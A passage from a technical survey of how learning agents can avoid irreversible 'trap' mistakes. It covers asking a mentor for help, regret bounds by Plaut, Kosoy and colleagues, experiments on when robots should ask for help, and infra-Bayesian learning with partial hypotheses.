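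With another 12 people, confidence was significantly higher for corrections that the robot had a hypothesis for (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). A third group of 12 then corrected the robot as it learned. When the robot had no hypothesis for the correction, using the confidence estimate significantly reduced regret compared with treating every correction as meaningful (p = 0.001). When it had one, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348).

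Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of hypotheses makes misspecification harder to detect, because almost any single correction can fit some wrong hypothesis. The robot then needs many varied corrections before all its hypotheses fail. It also can't tell from low confidence whether it is missing a preference or has a poor model of how people move.

The designers still have to decide what the robot should do when its confidence is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest it could stop and ask when working jointly with a person, or ignore the correction and carry on when merely assisting. Ignoring the correction would be dangerous near a trap, where a push the robot can't explain may be its only warning. Milli and colleagues' robot instead obeys when it can't explain its orders, which is closer to deferring to a mentor.

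## Does asking for help in unfamiliar situations give a guarantee?

An agent can be guaranteed to act safely and perform well, without a prior over world-models, if it asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike those it has already asked about. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves this for environments that may contain traps. Instead of a prior, the proof assumes that the agent has a reliable measure of unfamiliarity and a mentor whose behavior it can learn, and that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

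### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut and colleagues begin with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. It may miss Heaven if it avoids an unknown action, and it may end up in Hell if it tries one. As in Kosoy's example of two environments with swapped actions, no learning method can guarantee high reward without a further assumption.

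Some researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as a completely safe policy, instead of ruling out traps or letting the agent start over. Plaut and colleagues let it ask for help.

The choice of regret measure can also hide the problem. Ebtekar and Cohen's regret bound compares the agent with a mentor who starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in Hell counts as doing well. Plaut and colleagues classify Cohen and Hutter's performance results as the same kind of comparison. They instead measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and earns 1 per step while the agent goes to Hell and earns 0, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1.

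Doing nothing is a weaker substitute for asking. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent without a mentor. The agent can abstain for a reward of 0, or follow a baseline policy for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where the baseline policy works, and it can't guarantee that its average regret will approach zero.

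### Checking the distance to past answers

In Plaut and colleagues' setting, the agent sees a state at each step, consisting of n numbers such as the wetness of the floor or the weight of a motor. They assume that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Cohen and Hutter's agent did not need this assumption.

The agent has a set of candidate policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight. It also keeps a record of the unfamiliar states it has asked about and the mentor's answers. At each step:

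1. The agent uses the weighted candidate policies to propose an action.
2. It finds the nearest state in its record where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is no such state, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to its record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help at random steps, even in familiar states, to update its weights. If a candidate policy gave the wrong answer, the agent divides that policy's weight by about 2.7. It then rescales all the weights. If the state is familiar, the agent still takes its own proposed action and uses the answer only for learning.

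Suppose the delivery robot's state is just the wetness of the floor, from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.05. In the past, the mentor drove on at a wetness of 0.30 and turned back at 0.42. The floor is now at 0.40, and the robot's candidate policies propose driving on. The mentor's answer at 0.42 is within ε but doesn't support driving on. The nearest answer that does is 0.10 away, which is more than ε, so the robot asks the mentor for help.

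The method works only if answers carry over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s. For some constant L and every pair of states s and s′:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

If L = 0.2 and a robot copies the mentor's answer from a state 0.05 away, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.01 lower than if it had followed the mentor's answer for its actual state.

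The inequality also limits how suddenly danger can appear. If the mentor drives on at a wetness of 0.40 and turns back at 0.41, driving on at 0.41 can be at most 0.002 less safe than turning back.

### Why the total risk stays small

Call a step a mistake if the agent's action differs from the one the mentor would have taken. The distance check limits the cost of each mistake to Lε, and learning from the random questions limits the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues set

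ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

where T is the number of steps the agent will run for. They set the expected number of random questions to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The table shows what this gives for one feature, a very simple class of mentor policies and L = 1, leaving out constant factors. The total cost is the sum of the reductions in the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Steps (T) | ε | Mistakes, at most about | Total cost, at most about |
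|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 330 | 0.33 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 21,000 | 0.02 |

The agent makes more mistakes over a longer horizon T, but each causes so much less loss that the total loss falls toward zero as T grows. The agent must know T at the start, although the standard technique of restarting with increasingly long horizons removes this requirement.

The last part of the proof uses the safety result to bound the regret. Plaut and colleagues apply the same inequality to the probabilities of the next state, so each mistake shifts at most Lε of the probability toward states the mentor would not have reached. Such a shift can lose no more than all the remaining reward, which is at most T. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total cost in the table, plus a smaller term for rewards lost directly through mistakes.

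The final bounds, leaving out constant factors, are:

Regret ≤ L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

Questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

Here d measures how varied the class of mentor policies is, and σ measures how evenly the environment spreads its states. D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits, and the bound uses the expected value of Dⁿ. Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero.

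### How many questions the agent asks

With many features, that share falls extremely slowly. The table uses only the factor T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)):

| Features (n) | ε for 1 million steps | Questions in 1 million steps | Steps needed before the agent asks only 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 0.87 | 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

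This is because the agent needs past answers close to almost every state it might meet. To have one about every 0.01 units, it needs about 100 answers along a line one unit long, 10,000 across a unit square and a million throughout a unit cube.

The other factors make the bounds even weaker. If ten features each range from 0 to 1, D can be as large as √10, which makes Dⁿ 100,000. The agent could then ask a question at every one of the million steps without exceeding the bound. The regret bound for ten features is also higher than the greatest possible regret unless the run lasts roughly 10⁴⁴ steps. These are worst-case limits, and a robot that mostly stays in a few corridors would probably ask much less. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded examples, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

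### What takes the place of a prior

The agent that asks for help doesn't have to compute a posterior over world-models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) pointed out this advantage for an earlier version of the method. The agent also doesn't observe its rewards, so the guarantee covers every reward function at once. But it does need to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

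Plaut and colleagues also call this assumption realizability. It is a smaller assumption than the pessimistic agent's because it concerns the mentor and not the world, but it can still be false. Each candidate policy gives exactly one action for each state, so none matches a mentor who sometimes drives on and sometimes turns back at the same wetness.

If the mentor's policy is not in the class, the distance check still limits the loss from each mistake, but the number of mistakes may no longer be small. If the agent makes a mistake on 10% of the million steps in the one-feature example, the limit on the total loss is 100,000 × 0.001 = 100, which gives no protection.

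The class must also be small enough to learn. One standard measure of its size is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can give every combination of answers. The rules "drive on if the wetness is below c" have a VC dimension of 1, because c can be chosen to give either answer for any single state, but no value of c makes the robot turn back on the drier of two floors and drive on over the wetter one.

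The 2024 paper proves that the agent needs a restriction of this kind. If the mentor could follow any policy, an agent that asks for help at a rate tending to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes one.

Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, an independent coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action lowers the chance of survival by 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and not at all at the edges, so local generalization holds with L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections. It can only guess there, so it's wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess lowers its chance of survival by 1 in 40,000 on average. Its chance of surviving all million steps is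 about 1 in 80,000.

A small VC dimension is enough only if no group of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. This condition limits how novel the states can be. If states with a new type of motor make up a thousandth of the baseline distribution, and the depot then switches entirely to that motor, σ can be at most 0.001 and the term 1/σ is at least 1,000. If the new states have no probability under the baseline, this version of the theorem doesn't apply. A second version allows any sequence of states but requires a class with finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the simple wetness rules fail if c can be any number.

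Local generalization is just as necessary. Without it, any mistake might be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that no agent that asks few questions can avoid every mistake, even if the class has finite VC dimension and the states are widely spread.

### When the distance leaves something out

Plaut and colleagues illustrate local generalization with X-rays. Two spots measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, alike in density and location, probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so a doctor's answer about one is useful for judging the other. But if the risk rises suddenly above 3 mm, a distance measure based only on size may violate this assumption.

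Suppose treating a spot just over 3 mm like one of exactly 3 mm lowers the patient's chance of avoiding serious harm by 0.2. Then L must be at least 2 per millimeter for a spot of 3.1 mm, 20 for 3.01 mm, and 200 for 3.001 mm, so no finite L is enough for every spot.

Their answer is that a better encoding, or way of representing the situation in numbers, would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need the encoding itself if it can find the distance to the nearest relevant state in its record. But that distance must still come from some encoding for which the inequality holds. If nobody knows about the change at 3 mm, it is hard to see how a designer would choose the right distance, or how the agent would learn it before a patient came to harm.

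A feature that is missing altogether causes a worse failure. Suppose the encoding records a spot's size but not its density, and the clinic begins to see a dense kind of spot that needs different treatment. In the record, a dense 3 mm spot is at distance zero from an ordinary 3 mm spot, so the agent doesn't ask about it. The mentor can see the density and gives different answers for two spots that look identical to the agent, so no candidate policy matches hers and both assumptions fail.

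The random questions may eventually expose the error, but the agent would have treated many of the dense spots wrongly by then. With one feature and a million steps, it asks at random about once in 32 patients. Even when a random question reveals a different answer, the rule for familiar states makes the agent carry out its own proposal for that patient.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent relies on perfect distances, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Real detectors make both kinds of error described in the previous section.

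### Kosoy's delegative agent

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help in an environment with traps. The method, delegative reinforcement learning, uses Bayesian hypotheses instead of distances. The bound requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor's policy, and one of them must be true. The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action.

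The agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses and delegates to the mentor if any of them assigns zero probability to the mentor taking that action in the current state.

The check works because the mentor takes only safe actions. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action the mentor might take according to it is safe. If the true hypothesis was never on the list, a dangerous action can pass the check. Suppose the new motor will burn down the depot, so the mentor would never use it, but she might according to every hypothesis on the list. Kosoy's agent may then use the motor without asking. Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask if its encoding placed the new motor more than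 ε from the old one.

When the true hypothesis is on its list, Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, because it learns which of her actions is best and then takes that one every time. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent comes close to the mentor's performance.

Kosoy's agent may also need far fewer answers. With an effective horizon of a million steps, the number of delegations is on the order of 32, ignoring other factors. But the bounds grow roughly with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by about 1,000. A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but it weakens the guarantee.

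### Experiments on when to ask

Researchers have tested practical rules for asking for help, though not Plaut and colleagues' algorithm itself. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) shows how an agent can lack the feature it needs to recognize a new situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the tests, where the agent often jumped over it and kept going right. A second program, trained with the coin in varying places, acted as the mentor.

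Across 1,000 test levels, asking for help when the agent was unsure of its next action gave better results than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random steps worked better than asking when unsure, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual image.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One saw the game's images, and asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The other saw only the agent's internal features, and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features probably didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no distance based on those features could show that the coin had moved.

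*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The team trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand control to an expert. The agent had mastered its training tasks but had never worked with the expert or seen the test tasks. Its score was its reward minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

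No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence beat a more complex detector of unusual inputs in 10 of them. Handing over at random, at a rate chosen in simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. When Danesh and colleagues trained a program on the test tasks to decide when to hand over, performance improved substantially in 10 environments. This suggests the methods they tested were too simple and better rules exist, but an agent in a new situation can't train on it in advance.

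Random asking works in these games, where the expert can help at many different moments, but that success doesn't carry over to traps. If a single step leads into a trap, an agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has an 80% chance of taking that step without asking.

Some tasks can't be done reliably without asking for help. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trained simulated household robots to move an object when the request could refer to several objects. Even after training, a robot that couldn't ask which one was meant did about as well as one that chose at random. A robot that could ask, with a language model playing the user, did significantly better in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar tasks. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the robot needed information that only someone else had.

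Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a program on 134 simulated missions to predict whether a robot could make progress alone and whether a person's help would be useful. They then tested it with 20 people, who each supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's object labels. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed a fixed rule, sending an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10. In the third, it based its alerts on the program's predictions.

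| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

These differences were all statistically significant, but differences in recovery time and trust were not. In a separate simulation, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more when it had help. The outdoor area was new to the program but had the same kinds of trouble as the simulation, such as narrow passages and dead ends. The program also learned to ask when help would speed up exploration, which is different from asking before an irreversible mistake.

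A robot can also ask for less help as it becomes more skilled. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system that learns when to let a robot's own policy act and when to use a correction or a separate program. Across five real manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, with human intervention only 0.77% of the time. In a ring-moving task, the share of control given to the robot's policy rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as that policy's success rate rose from zero to 88.33%. Much of the help came from other software, so the 0.77% figure understates how much help the robot needed.

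An agent that can ask only a limited number of questions may have few or none left when the situation changes. This happened in a pilot reported in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent could ask a language model for advice and its goal moved halfway through training. By then every method had about one question left, so the pilot couldn't show which would have adapted best.

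## Can hypotheses that describe only part of the world replace a true one?

An agent doesn't need a complete true model if its hypotheses describe only part of the world, but one of those hypotheses must still be true. The known performance guarantees also don't protect the agent from traps.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, a mathematics wiki, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning without realizability, based on imprecise probability. Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that such models have a long history.

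### A hypothesis as a set of distributions

Suppose an agent bets on a long series of coin tosses. Every even-numbered toss lands heads, but the odd-numbered tosses follow no rule the agent could describe, perhaps because another learner is choosing them. So the agent may have no complete world-model that is true, but the statement "every even-numbered toss is heads" is true whatever happens on the odd tosses.

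In infra-Bayesianism, the statement that all even tosses are heads can be a hypothesis. It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which the statement is certain to be true. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in the set. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set, so it has Knightian uncertainty about the odd tosses.

These sets are convex, so any weighted average of two members is also a member, and they include their limit points. Researchers call such a set a credal set. Including the averages doesn't affect the worst case, because an average of two values is never below the lower one.

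The agent judges a policy by its guaranteed value, which is the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it. Suppose a correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and passing earns 0.6:

| Policy | Even tosses | Odd tosses, worst case | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guess heads on even tosses and pass on odd ones | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

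The agent therefore passes on the odd tosses. Guessing at random on them would guarantee only 0.5 each time.

If the odd tosses also all landed heads, this agent would lose 0.2 per toss compared with one that always guessed heads. But "every toss is heads" would then also be true. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with both hypotheses in its class can learn to use the more profitable one.

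### Why updates keep the value of ruled-out branches

An agent that plans for the worst case can't simply apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, because it might then abandon a good plan halfway through.

A hidden card is red or blue, and the agent has no probabilities for the two colors. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the agent earns 1 if the card is red and 0 if it is blue. If it lands heads, the agent can either bet on blue, which earns 1 if the card is blue and 0 otherwise, or take a fixed payment of 0.4. Before the toss, its two plans have these expected values:

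| Plan if the coin lands heads | Card is red | Card is blue | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the payment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Betting on blue is the better plan because it balances what the agent would earn after tails. But if the coin lands heads and the agent ignores what it would have earned after tails, it takes the payment, because the bet's worst case is then 0 and the payment's is 0.4. An agent that will predictably do this is guaranteed only 0.2 from the start, not 0.5.

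The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by storing two things for each distribution: the weight of the branch that happened, and the value that the plan would have earned on the branches that didn't. The agent then evaluates an action as

weight × (expected reward from here on) + (value carried forward)

After heads, the weight is 0.5 for both colors. The value carried forward is 0.5 if the card is red and 0 if it is blue. The worst case is therefore still 0.5 for betting on blue and 0.2 for taking the payment. The final rescaling doesn't change the order of these two options.

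The agent counts earnings it can no longer collect because they affect which color is the worst case, and therefore which plan it can consistently follow. If the set has only one distribution, the carried-forward value is the same for every action, so it makes no difference and the update is equivalent to Bayes' rule.

### Two ways to plan for the worst

Cohen and Hutter's agent also plans for a worst case, but only among the more probable complete world-models. That set may contain only one model, as it did for the delivery robot after 500 safe runs, and that model may be wrong about a new motor.

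An infra-Bayesian robot could have the hypothesis "the old motor fails once in 1,000 runs, and new motors may do anything". The 500 safe runs support the claim about the old motor but don't limit what a new motor may do. The new motor's worst case is still a failed run, which earns 0.1, so the robot uses the courier, which earns 0.7. No number of further runs with the old motor would change this choice.

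But a learning agent usually has more than one hypothesis. Suppose the robot must choose between the courier and the new motor, and its hypothesis class also contains "the new motor never fails". If that hypothesis is true, a robot that always uses the courier loses 0.3 per run. The robot must therefore try the motor to keep its regret low whichever hypothesis is true.

This makes infra-Bayesian learners less cautious than their worst-case rule suggests. They are pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves unspecified, but a learner with low regret must often be optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak design their learner to be optimistic in this way. Cohen and Hutter's agent is instead pessimistic about which hypothesis is true and relies on its mentor to explore.

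### Learning which hypotheses fit

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies agents that choose one action per round. A hypothesis gives each action a set of possible distributions over outcomes. The environment may pick a different distribution from the set each round, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. In the coin example, one round could be two tosses.

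They define regret over T rounds as

T × (best guaranteed value under a true hypothesis) − (expected total reward)

If the agent's regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis in the class, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees. The agent doesn't have to match the best action in hindsight, which would be infeasible in some of these environments because regret against that action would have to grow exponentially with episode length.

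A set of distributions doesn't give an observation a single probability, so ordinary Bayesian updating can't rank the hypotheses. For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy use a method that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's forecast. If a hypothesis is true and the forecast falls outside its set, its bettor tends to make money. The method chooses odds that keep total wealth constant whatever happens, so no bettor can keep profiting forever.

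This limits the total forecasting error relative to a true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the total is at most ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Each round's error is a squared distance that ranges from 0 to 1, and it is zero when the forecast lies inside the true hypothesis's set. With 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 9.9, however many rounds there are.

A forecast can lie inside that set and still overestimate the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7, and the action actually earns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too high. The market therefore has an extra, pessimistic bettor that profits from such overestimates.

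### How quickly the agent learns

Appel and Kosoy prove one of their regret bounds for tasks that the agent repeats many times. Each episode has H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions. A hypothesis gives a set of distributions over the reward and the next state for each state and action. Over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most about

H × √(S³ × A × T)

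With 100 times as many episodes, this bound grows tenfold, so the bound on average loss per episode falls tenfold. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

The bound can be loose for a long time. With 20 steps, ten states and four actions, it is about 1,265 × √T over T episodes. Appel and Kosoy scale the rewards so that regret can't exceed about one unit per episode, and the bound falls below that limit only after 1.6 million episodes.

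The proof relies on partial hypotheses, each of which assigns one recommended action to every state, limits how badly that action can turn out, and doesn't constrain the results of any other action. Every hypothesis in the original class has a corresponding partial hypothesis that is true whenever the original is, and low regret against the partial hypothesis implies low regret against the original. The agent can therefore learn to act well without learning what most actions do.

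For another setting, robust linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy improved Kosoy's earlier regret bound. The new bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the hypothesis space rather than the square of that number. Neither result comes with a fast algorithm.

### Which problems a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026) found a special case of robust linear bandits that has a polynomial-time learner, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Actions and outcomes are points in balls that may have many dimensions. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome. An adversary controls whatever the equations leave undetermined.

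A simple version of their learner works in blocks:

1. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible for each action.
2. It picks the action with the best worst case in this region. If the region has no possible outcome for some action, it picks such an action to learn about it.
3. It repeats the action for a whole block and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region.

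The learner doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis completely. If the adversary never uses some freedom that the equations allow, the learner never needs to learn about it. When the adversary does something new, the learner may lose a block's worth of reward, but such surprises can happen only a limited number of times.

That limit can exceed the number of blocks in the run. If actions and outcomes each have two dimensions and the run lasts a million rounds, the learner uses 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and the proof allows it to do poorly in up to 153.

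The regret of this version grows as about T^(2/3). Ending a block early when the results look wrong reduces the growth to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on √T. Kosoy and Pathak report that the language model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, and that they wrote the detailed proofs in the appendix with AI help over many rounds of revision.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a fast learner for it would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Three such changes are:

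- The outcomes form a simplex, like a list of shares that add up to one.
- The actions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a cube.
- The effect of an outcome in the equations depends on the action.

In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which this is easy but learning is still hard.

A depot would be much more complicated than any of these problems. Many of its quantities are shares or probabilities, which form a simplex, so the efficient learner doesn't apply to them directly. Hardness results concern the hardest problems of a given type, so a particular depot might be easier.

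### The first implementation

The workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes what it presents as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores only the corners of each set, since one of them always gives the worst case. When given a set with a single member, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four simple environments.

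They then tested it on a choice between two arms. Each pull earns 1 or 0, and an unknown mechanism resets the chances of success every round. The chance of success is always between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it earns an average of 0.3 less per round than the better arm would, while an agent that always pulls the first arm could earn 0.5 less.

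This shows that the agent follows its rule, but it isn't strong evidence against Bayesian agents, because the ones in the comparison were certain of a single extreme environment. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that gave equal weight to all the allowed environments would also choose the second arm.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses what the agent will do. The agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor predicts that the agent will take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy tested, but it knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

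The most relevant experiment included a danger. One arm earned 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky and ordinary probabilities for the rest. The Bayesian agents below chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

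| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

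In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was about 100 times as high as the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls, which seems to be nearly the whole run. The agent learned which arm gave the higher reward, then avoided it because it could be a trap.

Aryal and colleagues call the wrong prior "misspecified", but the Bayesian agent's hypothesis class included the true kind of world, with a weight of 1%. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a poor prior, not of a class that lacks the truth. The infra-Bayesian agent also had both kinds of world in its set. Either type of agent would have pulled the dangerous arm if none of its hypotheses had included the risk.

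The implementation handles only small problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### What must still be true

Infra-Bayesian guarantees replace realizability with a weaker assumption. The class must include a hypothesis whose set of distributions contains the true one after every history and for every action. Kosoy and Pathak state that their class must contain a true hypothesis, but that this hypothesis need only partly specify the environment.

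Designers can always satisfy the assumption by including the hypothesis "anything can happen", but it doesn't help the agent choose, because every action has the same worst case under it. The catch-all hypothesis that gave every action a value of zero had the same problem. A more specific hypothesis gives a better guarantee but is more likely to be false.

One useful middle ground is to describe the world coarsely. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, explains that a model that uses sets of distributions can merge many detailed states into a few and still guarantee performance in the detailed world. A depot model could have two states for each corridor, "clear" and "blocked", and leave open what causes a corridor to change from one to the other. Describing the world coarsely also helps with Demski and Garrabrant's problem of an agent smaller than its world, because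 the agent doesn't need to simulate whatever it leaves open.

### When something new happens

The guarantee still holds if a new event is among those a true hypothesis leaves open. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car whose sensors cover only its immediate surroundings. Unknown objects can enter this area, and the kinds of object may vary from day to day in complicated ways. A hypothesis can describe how the car moves without predicting what will appear.

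The agent may not even need to notice that something is new. The disaster twins in an earlier section protected the robot only if its sensors could identify the new motor. By contrast, the hypothesis "whatever the motor, at most 60% of runs fail" stays true even if someone changes the motor overnight and the sensors don't detect it. This hypothesis guarantees an average of only 0.46 per run, so the robot would use the courier.

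The robot could also have a narrower hypothesis, "at most 1% of runs fail", so that it can benefit from a good motor. While the old motor is in place, both hypotheses are true and the robot learns to rely on the narrower one. The new motor fails in half of all runs, which makes the narrower hypothesis false. The 60% hypothesis is still true, so the robot would break its regret bound if it kept using the new motor forever, as it did in the earlier example with three complete models.

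The bound doesn't require a quick response, however. In 500 runs with the old motor, the robot earned about 150 more than the courier would have. Each run with the new motor earns 0.15 less than the courier, so the robot could make nearly 1,000 such runs before its total fell to the courier's level. Its regret would be zero until then. A good learner might switch much earlier, but this guarantee concerns the total over the whole run and not the first steps after a change. (These figures follow from Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret and are not a published result.)

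If the event contradicts every hypothesis in the class, there is no guarantee. For example, if an agent's only hypothesis is that even-numbered tosses land heads, a single tails on one of those tosses contradicts it. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm discards a hypothesis when its accumulated error passes a limit. If no hypotheses remain, the rule for choosing actions treats all actions as equally good. Designers could hand control to a mentor at this point, but the handover would come late, like the statistical alarms discussed earlier.

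### Traps

Appel and Kosoy's agent starts each episode afresh, so it can never do permanent damage. Their bounds are therefore of little use in a world with traps, even if one of the hypotheses allows for traps.

Suppose the new motor burns down the depot on its first run, and nothing earns any reward afterwards. The courier's reward drops from 0.7 to 0. A hypothesis gives the courier the same set of possible distributions in every round, so a true one must allow the courier to earn 0. The guaranteed value under every true hypothesis is then zero, so the robot has no regret despite the fire. Designers could avoid this by treating the robot's whole working life as a single episode, but then it would have only one episode to learn from.

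Optimism about hypotheses makes this worse. A learner that must have low regret if the hypothesis "the new motor never fails" is true has to try the motor at some point. An agent with permanent Knightian uncertainty about the motor, like the agent in Aryal and colleagues' experiment, would avoid the fire but never learn that a good motor was harmless.

A mentor could offer a way around this choice. The robot could have deferring to her as one of its actions, and a hypothesis such as "the mentor never causes a fire and earns at least 0.6 on average". This hypothesis is much weaker than an exact model of what she will do after every history, and it could stay true if she changed her methods or met a motor that nobody had seen before. None of these papers proves a regret bound for such an agent.

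## Can the agent stop asking if new kinds of situation keep arriving?

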